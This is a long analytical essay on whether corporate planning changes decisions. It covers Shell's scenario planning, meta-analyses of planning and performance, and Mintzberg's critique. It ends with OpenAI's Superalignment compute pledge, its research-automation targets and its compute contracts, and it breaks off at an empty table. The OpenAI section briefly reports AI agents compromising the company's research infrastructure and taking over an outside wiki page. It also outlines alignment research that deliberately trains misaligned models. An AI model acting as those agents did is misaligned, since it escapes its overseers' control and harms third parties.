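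Turnbull's evidence fits this well. A Shell report of May 1973 recommended that importing countries save energy. This seems odd advice from an oil company, but saving energy would weaken OPEC and make state control less likely. Shell could easily have had both motives, since it had good reason to want its own refiners to stop building and also wanted governments to leave it alone.

However, the planners' papers Andersson uses are better evidence of what the planners hoped to achieve than of what executives did with their work. Planners would naturally describe their work as important to the company's future.

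### After the embargo

Wack writes that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts. But the embargo would have convinced them without any scenarios, and it convinced every other oil company too. He argues that Shell adapted faster because its managers around the world already shared a picture of the new situation and could act on it without waiting for London. That is plausible for a group of some 300 companies, but testing it would require comparing how quickly Shell and its rivals cut their investment plans, which Wack doesn't do.

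Jefferson gives more specific cases of the team influencing decisions, which in his experience it did mainly by discouraging investment when managers were too hopeful. In 1975, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion, he persuaded its planners that orders had recovered only because customers were rebuilding their stocks. In 1981, when senior managers in refining wanted a case for expansion, he talked them out of it using a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the oil price rose sharply and then fell. These are recollections of his own successes, but he names the business, the year and the proposal, and decisions not to build are the effect one would expect if the scenarios worked.

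The editors' introduction to Wack's article describes another decision from 1981. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies built up stocks, while Shell sold its surplus before the price fell. Jefferson's European office had issued "Hard Times" in November 1979, so the traders could have known of it, but nobody has produced a document that connects it to the sale.

Jefferson also describes a serious failure over Iran. In March 1976 he came to suspect that the Shah's opponents would eventually overthrow him, but only one colleague on the team agreed. Shell's scenarios did not mention the possibility of a coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia until June 1978, a few months before the Shah fell. Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who preferred a scenario of returning prosperity, and says they did not prepare soon enough for the later collapse in oil prices.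 He clearly felt that Wack had taken too much of the credit, and he quotes an email in which Davidson agrees. Even so, the June 1978 date supports his main point about Iran.

### How the story grew

Popular accounts credit Shell's scenario planners with large financial gains. Mind Tools, a management training site, reports that Shell rose from seventh to second most profitable oil company in a single year and values the planners' work at billions of dollars. Shell (2013), a book marking forty years of the company's scenarios, claims gains in the billions from refineries that Shell sold or did not replace. Shell may well have saved money this way over the following decade, but those savings are unlikely to explain a jump in one year. By Wack's own figure, a new plant took about five years to bring into service, so a refinery that Shell decided against in late 1972 could hardly have affected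 its profits in 1974.

Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces much of the legend to business publishing. From 1989 the journalist Art Kleiner portrayed Wack as a corporate heretic whose years with Eastern spiritual teachers had taught him to see what others missed. Kleiner also ghostwrote the best-known books by two other former Shell planners. By then, former Shell planners were selling scenarios to large companies through a consultancy, the Global Business Network. An earlier article by two team members, rejected by *Harvard Business Review*, had described a fairly ordinary method for thinking about oil supply. Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios led directly to better strategy or profits.

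Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts did influence the company. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because there is good evidence for the diversification and the lobbying but not for the profits. Even Kleiner's 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business concedes that Shell made costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, two former Shell planners, wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2013 that Shell's kind of scenario planning had never really been about predicting the future.

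### Experiments on judgement

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask people for a judgement before and after they see the scenarios. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported experiments, largely with business students, in which people generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, such as a future price, after working with scenarios. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, since most people's are too narrow. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that a scenario exercise made management students less prone to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. But students have no budget or career at stake in their answers.

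Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three field experiments in which expert practitioners judged several long-range investments. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) describe the design in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*. The subject was transport infrastructure, and the participating companies and agencies meant to use the four scenarios in their own planning. Two to six days before the workshop, and before seeing the scenarios, each participant said whether to invest in each item on a list. The researchers then compared these answers with the participants' judgements after using the scenarios.

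Contrary to the earlier work, the scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. Their judgement of each investment changed according to the scenario they had used. For example, experts came to favour a wider port channel if it was useful in their scenario and turned against it if it was useless. Across a group using different scenarios, such changes can cancel out.

Scenarios can therefore change experienced people's minds, but the direction depends on which scenarios they see, so it also depends on who writes them. This fits Shell's history rather well, since its planners wrote about expensive oil and growing nuclear power and the company then bought into nuclear power. The finding also makes Andersson's suspicion more reasonable, because a set of scenarios in which state control always ends badly should turn readers against it. But the experiments measured opinions,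 and researchers would have to follow the same organisations for years to learn whether they spent their money differently, or better.

### Why the unit lasted

The scenario team continued after Wack and Newland both retired in 1982, while other oil companies were cutting their planning staffs. Its small size probably helped. Fosbrook counts about ten people for most of the 1970s, compared with about 200 planners at GE's headquarters. The team also had no power to reject a division's budget, so Shell's line managers had less reason to resent it than GE's managers had to resent the staff who checked their binders.

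Shell also changed its procedures around the scenarios. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write that senior leaders took more ownership of the later scenarios. These had far more impact than the famous early ones, even if they were less brilliant. Achieving this took training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. Schoemaker and van der Heijden (1992), in *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell*, had already described methods for making scenarios useful to line managers and feeding what business units learned into the group's plans. All of these writers teach or sell scenario planning, so their praise should be discounted somewhat, but American civilian agencies under programme budgeting never made the changes they describe.

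Scenario planning survived at Shell, but it did not always have influence. Andersson finds a rift between the planners and Shell's management by the 1980s, when the planners thought the age of cheap fossil fuel was over. In 1985 and 1986 Shell staff wrote an internal study, *The Greenhouse Effect*, which the company circulated more widely in 1988. The study recognised that burning fossil fuels could severely disturb the climate and argued that only governments could tackle the whole problem. By 1989 the planners had a "Sustainable World" scenario in which environmental pressure would restructure the industry. Andersson names no oil or gas project that Shell gave up as a result of this work.

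The work also became more regular and more public. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) reports that Shell was issuing global scenarios every three years by 2005. In 2008 Shell published energy scenarios reaching to 2050, which *Thinking long-term* (Millett, 2011) follows up. Jeremy Bentham, a former head of the scenario unit, said in ICAEW's *How scenarios help navigate an uncertain world* that Shell's engineers want to see graphs and models, but that these should support a broader kind of thinking.

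In a later study of Shell's actual investments in Russia from 1994 to 2016, Vecchiato found that the scenarios missed major events but helped managers adapt to them. During that period, Shell had to hand half of its stake in the Sakhalin-2 gas project to the Russian state company Gazprom. Adapting well to such a loss has some value, but much less than one would expect from Wack's reputation.

In 2025 the unit published three energy scenarios: one with fast growth driven by artificial intelligence, one in which countries put their own security first, and one in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. Shell promotes its scenarios with testimonials from outsiders such as the economics writer Tim Harford, but states in a cautionary note that they are not its strategy or business plan. In 1972 Shell asked its refining companies to test their strategies against the scenarios. The published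 scenarios carry no such requirement, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether any investment had to pass a test.

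## What studies of many firms found about planning

General Electric and Shell are in the textbooks because something dramatic happened to them, so they are a poor guide to what planning does for an ordinary company. From about 1970, management scholars asked large numbers of firms how formally they planned and compared the answers with how well the firms had done. The usual measure of the relationship is a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

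Individual studies disagreed widely. Across the 26 studies analyzed in Miller and Cardinal's *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (1994), the correlation between planning and sales growth ranged from −0.31 to 0.75, and the correlation between planning and profitability from −0.21 to 0.71, according to Wolf and Floyd. Small samples explain some of that spread, since some early studies covered as few as 14 firms. If the true correlation were 0.2, 95% of studies of 14 firms would find a correlation between −0.37 and 0.66.

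### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, which removes most of this noise. In 1991 Brian Boyd pooled 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. He thought poor measurement had hidden part of the true relationship. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, say Boyd's review found an extremely weak effect at best, and Mintzberg lists it among the failed attempts to prove that planning pays.

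Later reviews were more favourable to planning. Miller and Cardinal concluded that planning improves performance and attributed the disagreement between studies mainly to differences in method. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, looked only at small firms. They found that planning helped, but that new firms gained less from it than established ones and that national culture also made a difference. The largest review so far, by Hamann, Halw and Guenther, covers 183 samples. TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023) gives the result as an unqualified yes. The correlation between planning and performance has been stable over time and is stronger in manufacturing than elsewhere.

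George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, publish the most detail. They pooled 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average was 0.229, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.186 to 0.271. About 92% of the variation between the results was more than chance would produce in studies of this size, which averaged 278 organisations each.

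### What a correlation of 0.229 amounts to

Squaring the correlation of 0.229 gives 0.052, so differences in planning are associated with about 5% of the variance in performance between organisations. The rest is associated with other factors, such as industry, products, managers and luck.

If we split the organisations into two halves by how much they plan, and again by how well they perform, about 57 of every 100 heavy planners would be in the better-performing half, compared with about 43 of every 100 light planners.

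A correlation of 0.229 explains only about five per cent of the variation in returns, but planning could still be worthwhile. Suppose returns on capital vary between firms with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A firm that plans one standard deviation more than average should then earn about 1.4 points more (0.229 × 6). On capital of $1 billion, that is $14 million a year, enough to employ many planners. The firm would gain this only if planning causes the higher return.

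### Managers grading themselves

Most of the 31 studies measured both planning and results with a single questionnaire. A manager who is pleased with the company will probably rate both highly, and this alone produces a correlation between them.

George and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the result depends on such choices. The table shows the correlations expected for formal planning in American private firms, calculated by adding up their coefficients, with the share of variance explained in brackets.

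| What researchers measured | One source for planning and results | More than one source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the organisation reached its goals | 0.39 (16%) | 0.25 (6%) |
| Financial results | 0.27 (7%) | 0.11 (1%) |
| Efficiency | 0.06 (under 1%) | −0.10 (1%) |

The correlation closest to what an investor would care about is 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variance. The estimates in the cells are rough. Only five of the studies looked at efficiency, and the gap between goals and financial results could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns has stronger statistical support. Judging planning by goals also favours it, because an organisation that plans writes its own goals and can make them easy.

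The correlation between planning and performance did not clearly differ between public and private organisations, or between American and foreign ones. Planning that involved many people correlated less strongly with performance than formal planning did, which surprised George and colleagues.

### Studies that nobody published

A researcher who finds no link between planning and profit may never publish the result, because it is less interesting. George and colleagues searched only journals in a major citation index, so they would have missed unpublished studies. They ran two standard tests for missing studies, one of which showed no significant problem and the other a serious one, and concluded that they could not rule the problem out.

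A conference paper, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), tried to correct for it. Its authors pooled 39 studies of 5,223 firms and found that planners outperformed non-planners by 0.257 standard deviations. This is a different scale from the correlations above, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 if the two groups are the same size. They then applied a method called trim and fill, which looks for places where small, unfavourable studies seem to be missing, adds imitations of them, and averages again. The difference fell to 0.109, and the interval around it included zero. (The abstract prints the lower limit as −0.235, but an interval centred on 0.109 would need −0.0235, so someone probably dropped a zero.)

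Trim and fill is guesswork about studies that nobody has seen, and it can overcorrect when studies differ for reasons other than publication bias, as these certainly do. But it removed more than half of the effect.

### Growth first, then the plan

By following the same firms for several years, researchers can test Weidenbaum and Rockwood's suspicion that successful firms can simply afford planners. The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveyed small firms every year from 1994–95 to 1997–98, and *Longitudinal Analysis of Relationships Between Planning and Performance in Small Firms* (Gibson and Cassar, 2005) used the answers of 2,956 of them. About 16% had a written plan in all four years, 44% never had one, and the rest had one in some years but not others.

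The regular planners grew faster than the firms that never planned, as in most earlier studies. But Gibson and Cassar could also see when a firm went from having no plan to having one. Firms that took up planning in 1996 or 1997 had already been adding staff faster than other firms the year before, and they grew no faster than the rest once they had a plan. Six of the 24 tests of growth before the plan were significant at the usual 5% level, compared with one of the 32 tests of growth after it, about as many as chance would produce.

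This makes sense, since a firm that has grown from 12 employees to 40 has more to write down, and its bank may ask for a plan. But the study followed firms for at most two years after they started planning. It also included only firms that stayed in business for all four years, so Gibson and Cassar could not have seen whether planning helps firms survive.

Mole and Goswami (2025), in *Small Business Planning is Sticky but neither a Universal Practice*, show how much the measured link between planning and productivity depends on the method. They used a British survey of small firms from 2015 to 2023 and measured productivity as sales per employee. In a simple comparison, planners and non-planners differed significantly in only two of the nine years, with planners more productive in one and less productive in the other.

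They then matched each firm that had an up-to-date plan in 2023 with a similar firm that had none. The planners were about 10% more productive. Matching can only use what the survey recorded, such as size, age and exports, so a well-run firm with a plan may be paired with a badly run firm without one.

Finally, Mole and Goswami compared each firm's productivity in years with a plan and years without one, which cancels out any lasting difference in how well firms are run. They stress that the estimate for planning is now negative, at about 26% lower productivity, but that figure applies only to businesses with no employees and is statistically weak. For firms with employees, the model adds a correction for size, which brings the difference to 0.5% for firms with 1 to 9 staff, −0.1% for 10 to 49, and 1.5% for 50 to 249. Gaining or losing a plan therefore made practically no difference for small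 firms with employees.

I would trust this last comparison most if the data were better. In three of the eight pairs of years, almost no firm changed its answer about whether it had a plan, which is hard to believe. Errors like that push the estimate towards zero.

### Large firms over a decade

Large firms, not small ones, built planning units. Capon and colleagues studied 113 manufacturers from the Fortune 500, and interviewers spent one to two hours at each firm asking about its planning. When asked whether they regularly produced a formal corporate plan, 70 firms said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups' returns on capital differed by no more than chance could explain. Several of the firms that said yes turned out not to have a corporate plan in any useful sense.

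The researchers then sorted the firms by what their plans contained. Some plans set a strategy for where to put money over the long run, while others were budgets with trend projections added.

| Type of planning | Firms | Return on capital, 1977–81 | Still independent in 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic, at headquarters and in divisions | 24 | 12.0% | 67% |
| Strategic, in divisions only | 37 | 11.2% | 70% |
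| Financial, at headquarters | 34 | 10.5% | 39% |
| Financial, in divisions only | 11 | 9.2% | 55% |
| None | 7 | 13.2% | 29% |

The firms with no planning had the best average return, but only because one of them earned about 30%. Without that firm, their average is 10.4%. Capon and colleagues say that strategic planning appears to double a firm's chance of long-term survival. That is a little strong, since about 69% of the strategic planners were still independent in 1991, against about 43% of the financial planners, a rate 1.6 times as high. Independence is also an odd measure of success for the 1980s, when raiders bought up many American companies and often paid the shareholders well.

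This is still the best study of large firms, because the researchers judged the planning themselves and recorded their judgments years before they counted which firms had survived. But good management could produce both a thoughtful plan and a surviving company.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported a trial that gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. But the consultants introduced quality control, stock records and regular monitoring, not five-year plans. There seems to be no comparable trial of long-range planning in large companies, which would probably be unwilling to take part.

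### Profits are not decisions

Even a perfect estimate of planning's effect on profit would not show whether plans change decisions. In 1972, General Electric's planners kept the company out of a bigger gas turbine business. The plan changed a decision, possibly for the worse, and a study of returns would count that against planning, if it detected the effect at all. A firm can also prosper for years without using its plan. Mole and Goswami cite work by Karlsson and Honig, who found that entrepreneurs who wrote business plans rarely updated them or looked at them again.

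Critics made this point in the 1980s, and according to Wolf and Floyd, researchers turned to the effects of planning that come before profit, such as whether it helps divisions coordinate. By then interest was fading. The *Strategic Management Journal*, where much of this work appeared, published 32 articles on planning in the 1980s and only one between 2000 and the time of their review.

### Mintzberg's objection

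Mintzberg objected to the idea of strategic planning more than to its average returns. In 1994 he argued that planning rests on three fallacies: that a firm can predict its surroundings, that the people who make strategy can work apart from those who carry it out, and that a procedure can produce a strategy.

In George Steiner's survey of several hundred mostly large companies, planners mainly blamed their troubles on a lack of support from top managers and a company climate hostile to planning. Mintzberg replied that no management technique had ever had more support from the top. He thought planning itself created the hostility, by taking decisions away from the managers who had to live with them.

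### Predicting far enough ahead

Against Ansoff's 20% rule, Mintzberg also quoted a review by Hogarth and Makridakis, who called forecasts of two years or longer "notoriously inaccurate".

Energy demand is a fair test of long-range forecasting because it is large, slow-moving and well measured. *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey, reviews past forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Most of those made between 1950 and 1980 were too high. Actual use, about 99 quadrillion British thermal units, was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters published in the 1970s. Forecasters had not foreseen how much energy the economy could save after the oil shocks, and they had been too sure of their numbers.

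The country used about 76 quadrillion units of energy in 1973, and use had been growing by about 4% a year. Extending that growth gives about 220 quadrillion for 2000, more than twice the true figure, so Ansoff's standard was impossible to meet over twenty-seven years. The error didn't pass 20% until 1980, so a five-year plan written just before the embargo would have met the standard, which is a point in Ansoff's favor. But the standard is too loose to be much use over five years. Growth of 4% a year adds up to only 22% in that time, so a planner who expected no growth would normally have met it too.

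Mintzberg is right about long forecasts, but it is less clear that planning depends on them. Shell's planners tested decisions against several possible futures without choosing one. If planning needed a predictable world, it would be linked to better performance only in stable industries. In a 1999 study of 656 firms, Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt found the link in unstable industries as well, where firms also changed their plans more readily. The link appeared only after a firm had been planning for at least four years. This may explain why Gibson and Cassar saw no gain within two years, but the link may also appear late because firms that do badly give up planning before the fourth year.

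### Separating the planners from the managers

Planners at headquarters work from reports, which Mintzberg thought were a poor substitute for being there. Reports arrive late, leave out whatever is hard to count, and lose important details in averages. His example is the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where by one account the army's chief of staff learned only afterwards that he had been sending men through deep mud.

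The large oil companies seem to have reached a similar view. Robert Grant's 2003 study of eight of the biggest compared their planning in the 1990s with their planning at the end of the 1970s. Line managers had taken over most of the planning from headquarters staff. Plans covered fewer years, concentrated on performance targets, and contained less about particular projects and how to divide up the money. Discussion had replaced some of the paperwork. Headquarters set the targets and broad limits, and the business units worked out their strategies within them, an arrangement Grant called "planned emergence".

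Grant described how eight companies planned but had no oil company without planning to compare them with, so his study can't show that the change made them richer. Capon and colleagues' figures offer a little evidence. Firms with strategic plans only in their divisions had slightly better survival than firms that also combined those plans at headquarters, and nearly the same returns (11.2% against 12.0%), so the headquarters planners added little.

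George and colleagues found that planning did worse when it involved more people, the opposite of what we would expect if distance from the work were the main problem. However, only seven of their studies measured participation, and inviting many interested parties to comment on a plan is not the same as letting the managers who run a business write it.

### Strategy by procedure

Mintzberg objected most to the claim that a procedure can produce a strategy. He argued that planning can't do this because it takes things apart, and a new strategy has to combine them. *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (1994) gives the example of Edwin Land, whose three-year-old daughter asked in 1943 why she couldn't see a photograph straight away. Within an hour Land had conceived the instant camera, and planning procedures have no step for that kind of insight. Mintzberg wrote that other strategies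 emerge from small steps, as when one salesperson tries a product on a new kind of customer and colleagues copy the idea.

The evidence he and others often cited came from *Business Week*. In September 1984 the magazine went back to 33 company strategies it had described in 1979 and 1980. It judged that 19 had failed, run into trouble or been abandoned, and that 14 had succeeded. It is unclear whether 42% is a low success rate, because nobody checked a similar set of strategies that firms had arrived at without planners. The magazine had also picked strategies that made good stories, and there were two recessions between the original articles and the follow-up.

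Ansoff published his main reply in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991, answering an earlier version of Mintzberg's argument. He argued that learning by trial and error works when the world changes more slowly than the firm can respond, but that when it changes faster, a firm that waits for experience will be late. In his view, thinking first saves time and rules out the moves most likely to fail before the firm tries them. He had some evidence from a 1970 study of acquisitions by American manufacturers, in which he and his colleagues found that firms that planned their acquisitions did better on average, and more predictably, than firms that did not.

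Mintzberg responded with the example of Honda, whose managers went to the United States to sell large motorcycles and succeeded instead with the small ones their staff rode on errands. But Honda is only one company, and journals are less likely to cover firms whose experiments failed.

The acquisitions Ansoff studied suit a formal procedure because a firm can list the candidates and compare their prices. It is much harder to list products that nobody has thought of. Consistent with this distinction, Grant found that the oil companies he studied mostly made their biggest strategic decisions outside the planning system and wrote them into the plans later, as Eliasson had seen firms do in the 1970s. But trial and error has limits too. Mole and Goswami cite research on small businesses by Michael Frese and colleagues, in which owners who merely reacted to events did worst, while those who tackled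 their most pressing problem and stayed alert for opportunities did best.

Armstrong (1991), another defender of planning, reviewed 28 studies in *Strategic Planning Improves Manufacturing Performance* and pointed out that nine studies of manufacturers favoured planning and none found that it did harm. This agreement is impressive if the studies have different faults, but if successful firms tend to take up planning, all nine would be biased in its favour.

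George and colleagues went further and concluded that the critics' case seemed to lack empirical support. Their data count against the claim that planning generally damages firms. They don't show whether a procedure can invent a strategy, because a firm with a good idea and a tidy plan for carrying it out would score well on both planning and performance. Mintzberg did not object to such plans. He wanted to rename planning "strategic programming", the work of turning a strategy that managers already have into steps, budgets and schedules, and thought it suited organisations such as airlines, which have stable surroundings and many operations to coordinate. George and colleagues found that planning correlated most strongly with reaching goals, as one would expect if it mostly helps organisations carry out what they have already decided.

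## OpenAI's safety pledge, research dates and computing contracts

The studies of many firms could not separate the effect of a plan from the quality of the company that wrote it. OpenAI allows a closer comparison, because it has made three multi-year plans since 2023 under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. It pledged computing power to a safety research team, which lasted ten months. It set two dates for automating its own research, and says it met the first. It also signed contracts for data centres and chips, which have grown to hundreds of billions of dollars.

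### What OpenAI promised in 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and this team was to align systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, or by July 2027.

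The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power ("compute"). To build it, the researchers needed a way to train a model on tasks too hard for humans to mark, using other AI systems to help with the marking. They would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their methods caught them. All of this uses a lot of chips, so how much of the plan the team could carry out depended largely on the pledged compute.

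OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was dedicating 20% of the compute "we've secured to date to this effort", meaning the new team. Further down, it said the 20% was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, and it expected many teams to contribute.

Neither version had a yearly schedule. One person who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The readings that this person described would give the safety researchers these numbers of chips:

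| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The most generous reading would commit four times as much compute as either of the others. On the last one, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. All three are based on the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledged share of its total compute would shrink as the company bought more.

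OpenAI did set a demanding test for the research itself, and it let outsiders judge the result, which few corporate plans do. According to a footnote to the announcement, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the pledged 20% of compute. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave Superalignment far less than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

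Decisions were made at the quarterly review, where apparently nobody had to apply the safety pledge. American civilian agencies had the same problem with programme budgeting.

These sources were anonymous and had reason to be disappointed. They also had good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this and would fix it. Leike made much the same complaint as the anonymous sources under his own name, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

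The team still produced some research. Its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, was a first test of whether weak supervisors can train stronger systems. A small model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 usually did better than the small model, though worse than it would have with correct labels. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

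### Why the team ended, and OpenAI's account

Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Several of Kahn's sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute, and five said the shortages got worse after he stopped coming in. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's support had not been enough to prevent them.

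Both leaders left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that, according to OpenAI, this had begun "weeks ago", which would be before the resignations. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and described an approach that relied more on testing the models then in development and less on theories about future ones.

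This position is reasonable, since safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may well have more effect than a separate group. Jack Welch gave a similar reason for closing the planning staff at General Electric, but he kept the annual reviews, and OpenAI described no equivalent for its 20% pledge.

That July, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute it was giving to safety research, according to their letter on the site of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was keeping its promise, according to NDTV. He said the pledge covered at least 20% of the compute OpenAI "had secured", spread over several years, and had always been meant for safety work across the whole company.

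The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement describes the Superalignment work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. Kwon gave no figure for the compute used, and OpenAI seems never to have published one.

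### The safety teams that followed

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the merged research, according to The Decoder. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which Leike had already joined. That month, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had left.

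OpenAI also had an AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of such systems, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the capability. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, brought against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was closing the team. Members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. The newspaper also reports that Superalignment closed at the same time, which must be a mistake, since OpenAI confirmed that closure in May 2024.

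In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". By July he too had left, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language profile *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

So three units responsible for long-range safety closed in less than two years. OpenAI still had people testing and monitoring its models. The closures mostly removed people whose job was to think about future systems, and those people are the easiest to do without in any given quarter.

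### An intern by September 2026

During an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). This was a forecast, but in a post on X he called the dates internal goals, which makes them targets, and warned that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. Missing them had no stated consequence.

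On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the result.

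The measurements do show a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it had much more compute by then.

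Spending and hours measure only how much researchers use the agents. The closest evidence of whether the agents can do an intern's job is OpenAI's data on their success rates, which generally rose from January to July across tasks of different lengths. But an AI system graded the tasks, and the figures leave out those whose outcome was unclear. When the agents completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim.

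OpenAI probably met the date on a fair reading of its own words, though the wording could have been stricter. In his post on X, Altman had described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (specialised AI chips), but the announcement of success gives no GPU count for the agents. Unlike the Superalignment goal, the intern goal let OpenAI judge by itself whether it had succeeded.

The date's effect is harder to judge. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", so they may have influenced which projects got people and chips. But OpenAI also sells coding agents, and its competitors were racing to improve theirs, so OpenAI would very likely have built much the same tools without a date.

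### The 2028 goal and the pause in training

OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision on AI in general and on alignment. Superalignment's main idea was an automated alignment researcher, and this plan revives it as one use of a system that OpenAI wants anyway. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human input. It promises to slow or stop if it finds a risk unacceptable, but the announcement gives no threshold.

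OpenAI did pause some training that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down its training service, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them, for its latest models intended for release. Its compute use for this kind of training fell sharply. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also failed to disclose a separate incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

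On 7 August, early evidence that the new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities triggered further restrictions under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI published data on how it used its chips in the following week. In its analysis, reinforcement learning compute fell 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. We calculate from these figures that Astra had been using about a quarter of that compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

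So the August restrictions changed which models OpenAI trained but hardly reduced how much it trained. OpenAI declared the intern goal met a month later. The restrictions are still better evidence that a safety rule affected a decision than anything in the history of the 20% pledge, because OpenAI gave the dates and amounts.

### The contracts for chips and data centres

OpenAI's largest plans are for computing power. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a programme with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend $500 billion on American data centres in four years. The figure was a shared aim, and the contracts came later. Large data centres are usually described by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

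Goldman (2025) reported the AMD agreement in the table, and Fortune reported the first Amazon agreement. The total for Oracle comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), published by AIStockWire, a small website that keeps a running count of such deals.

| Date | Other party | Headline figure | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
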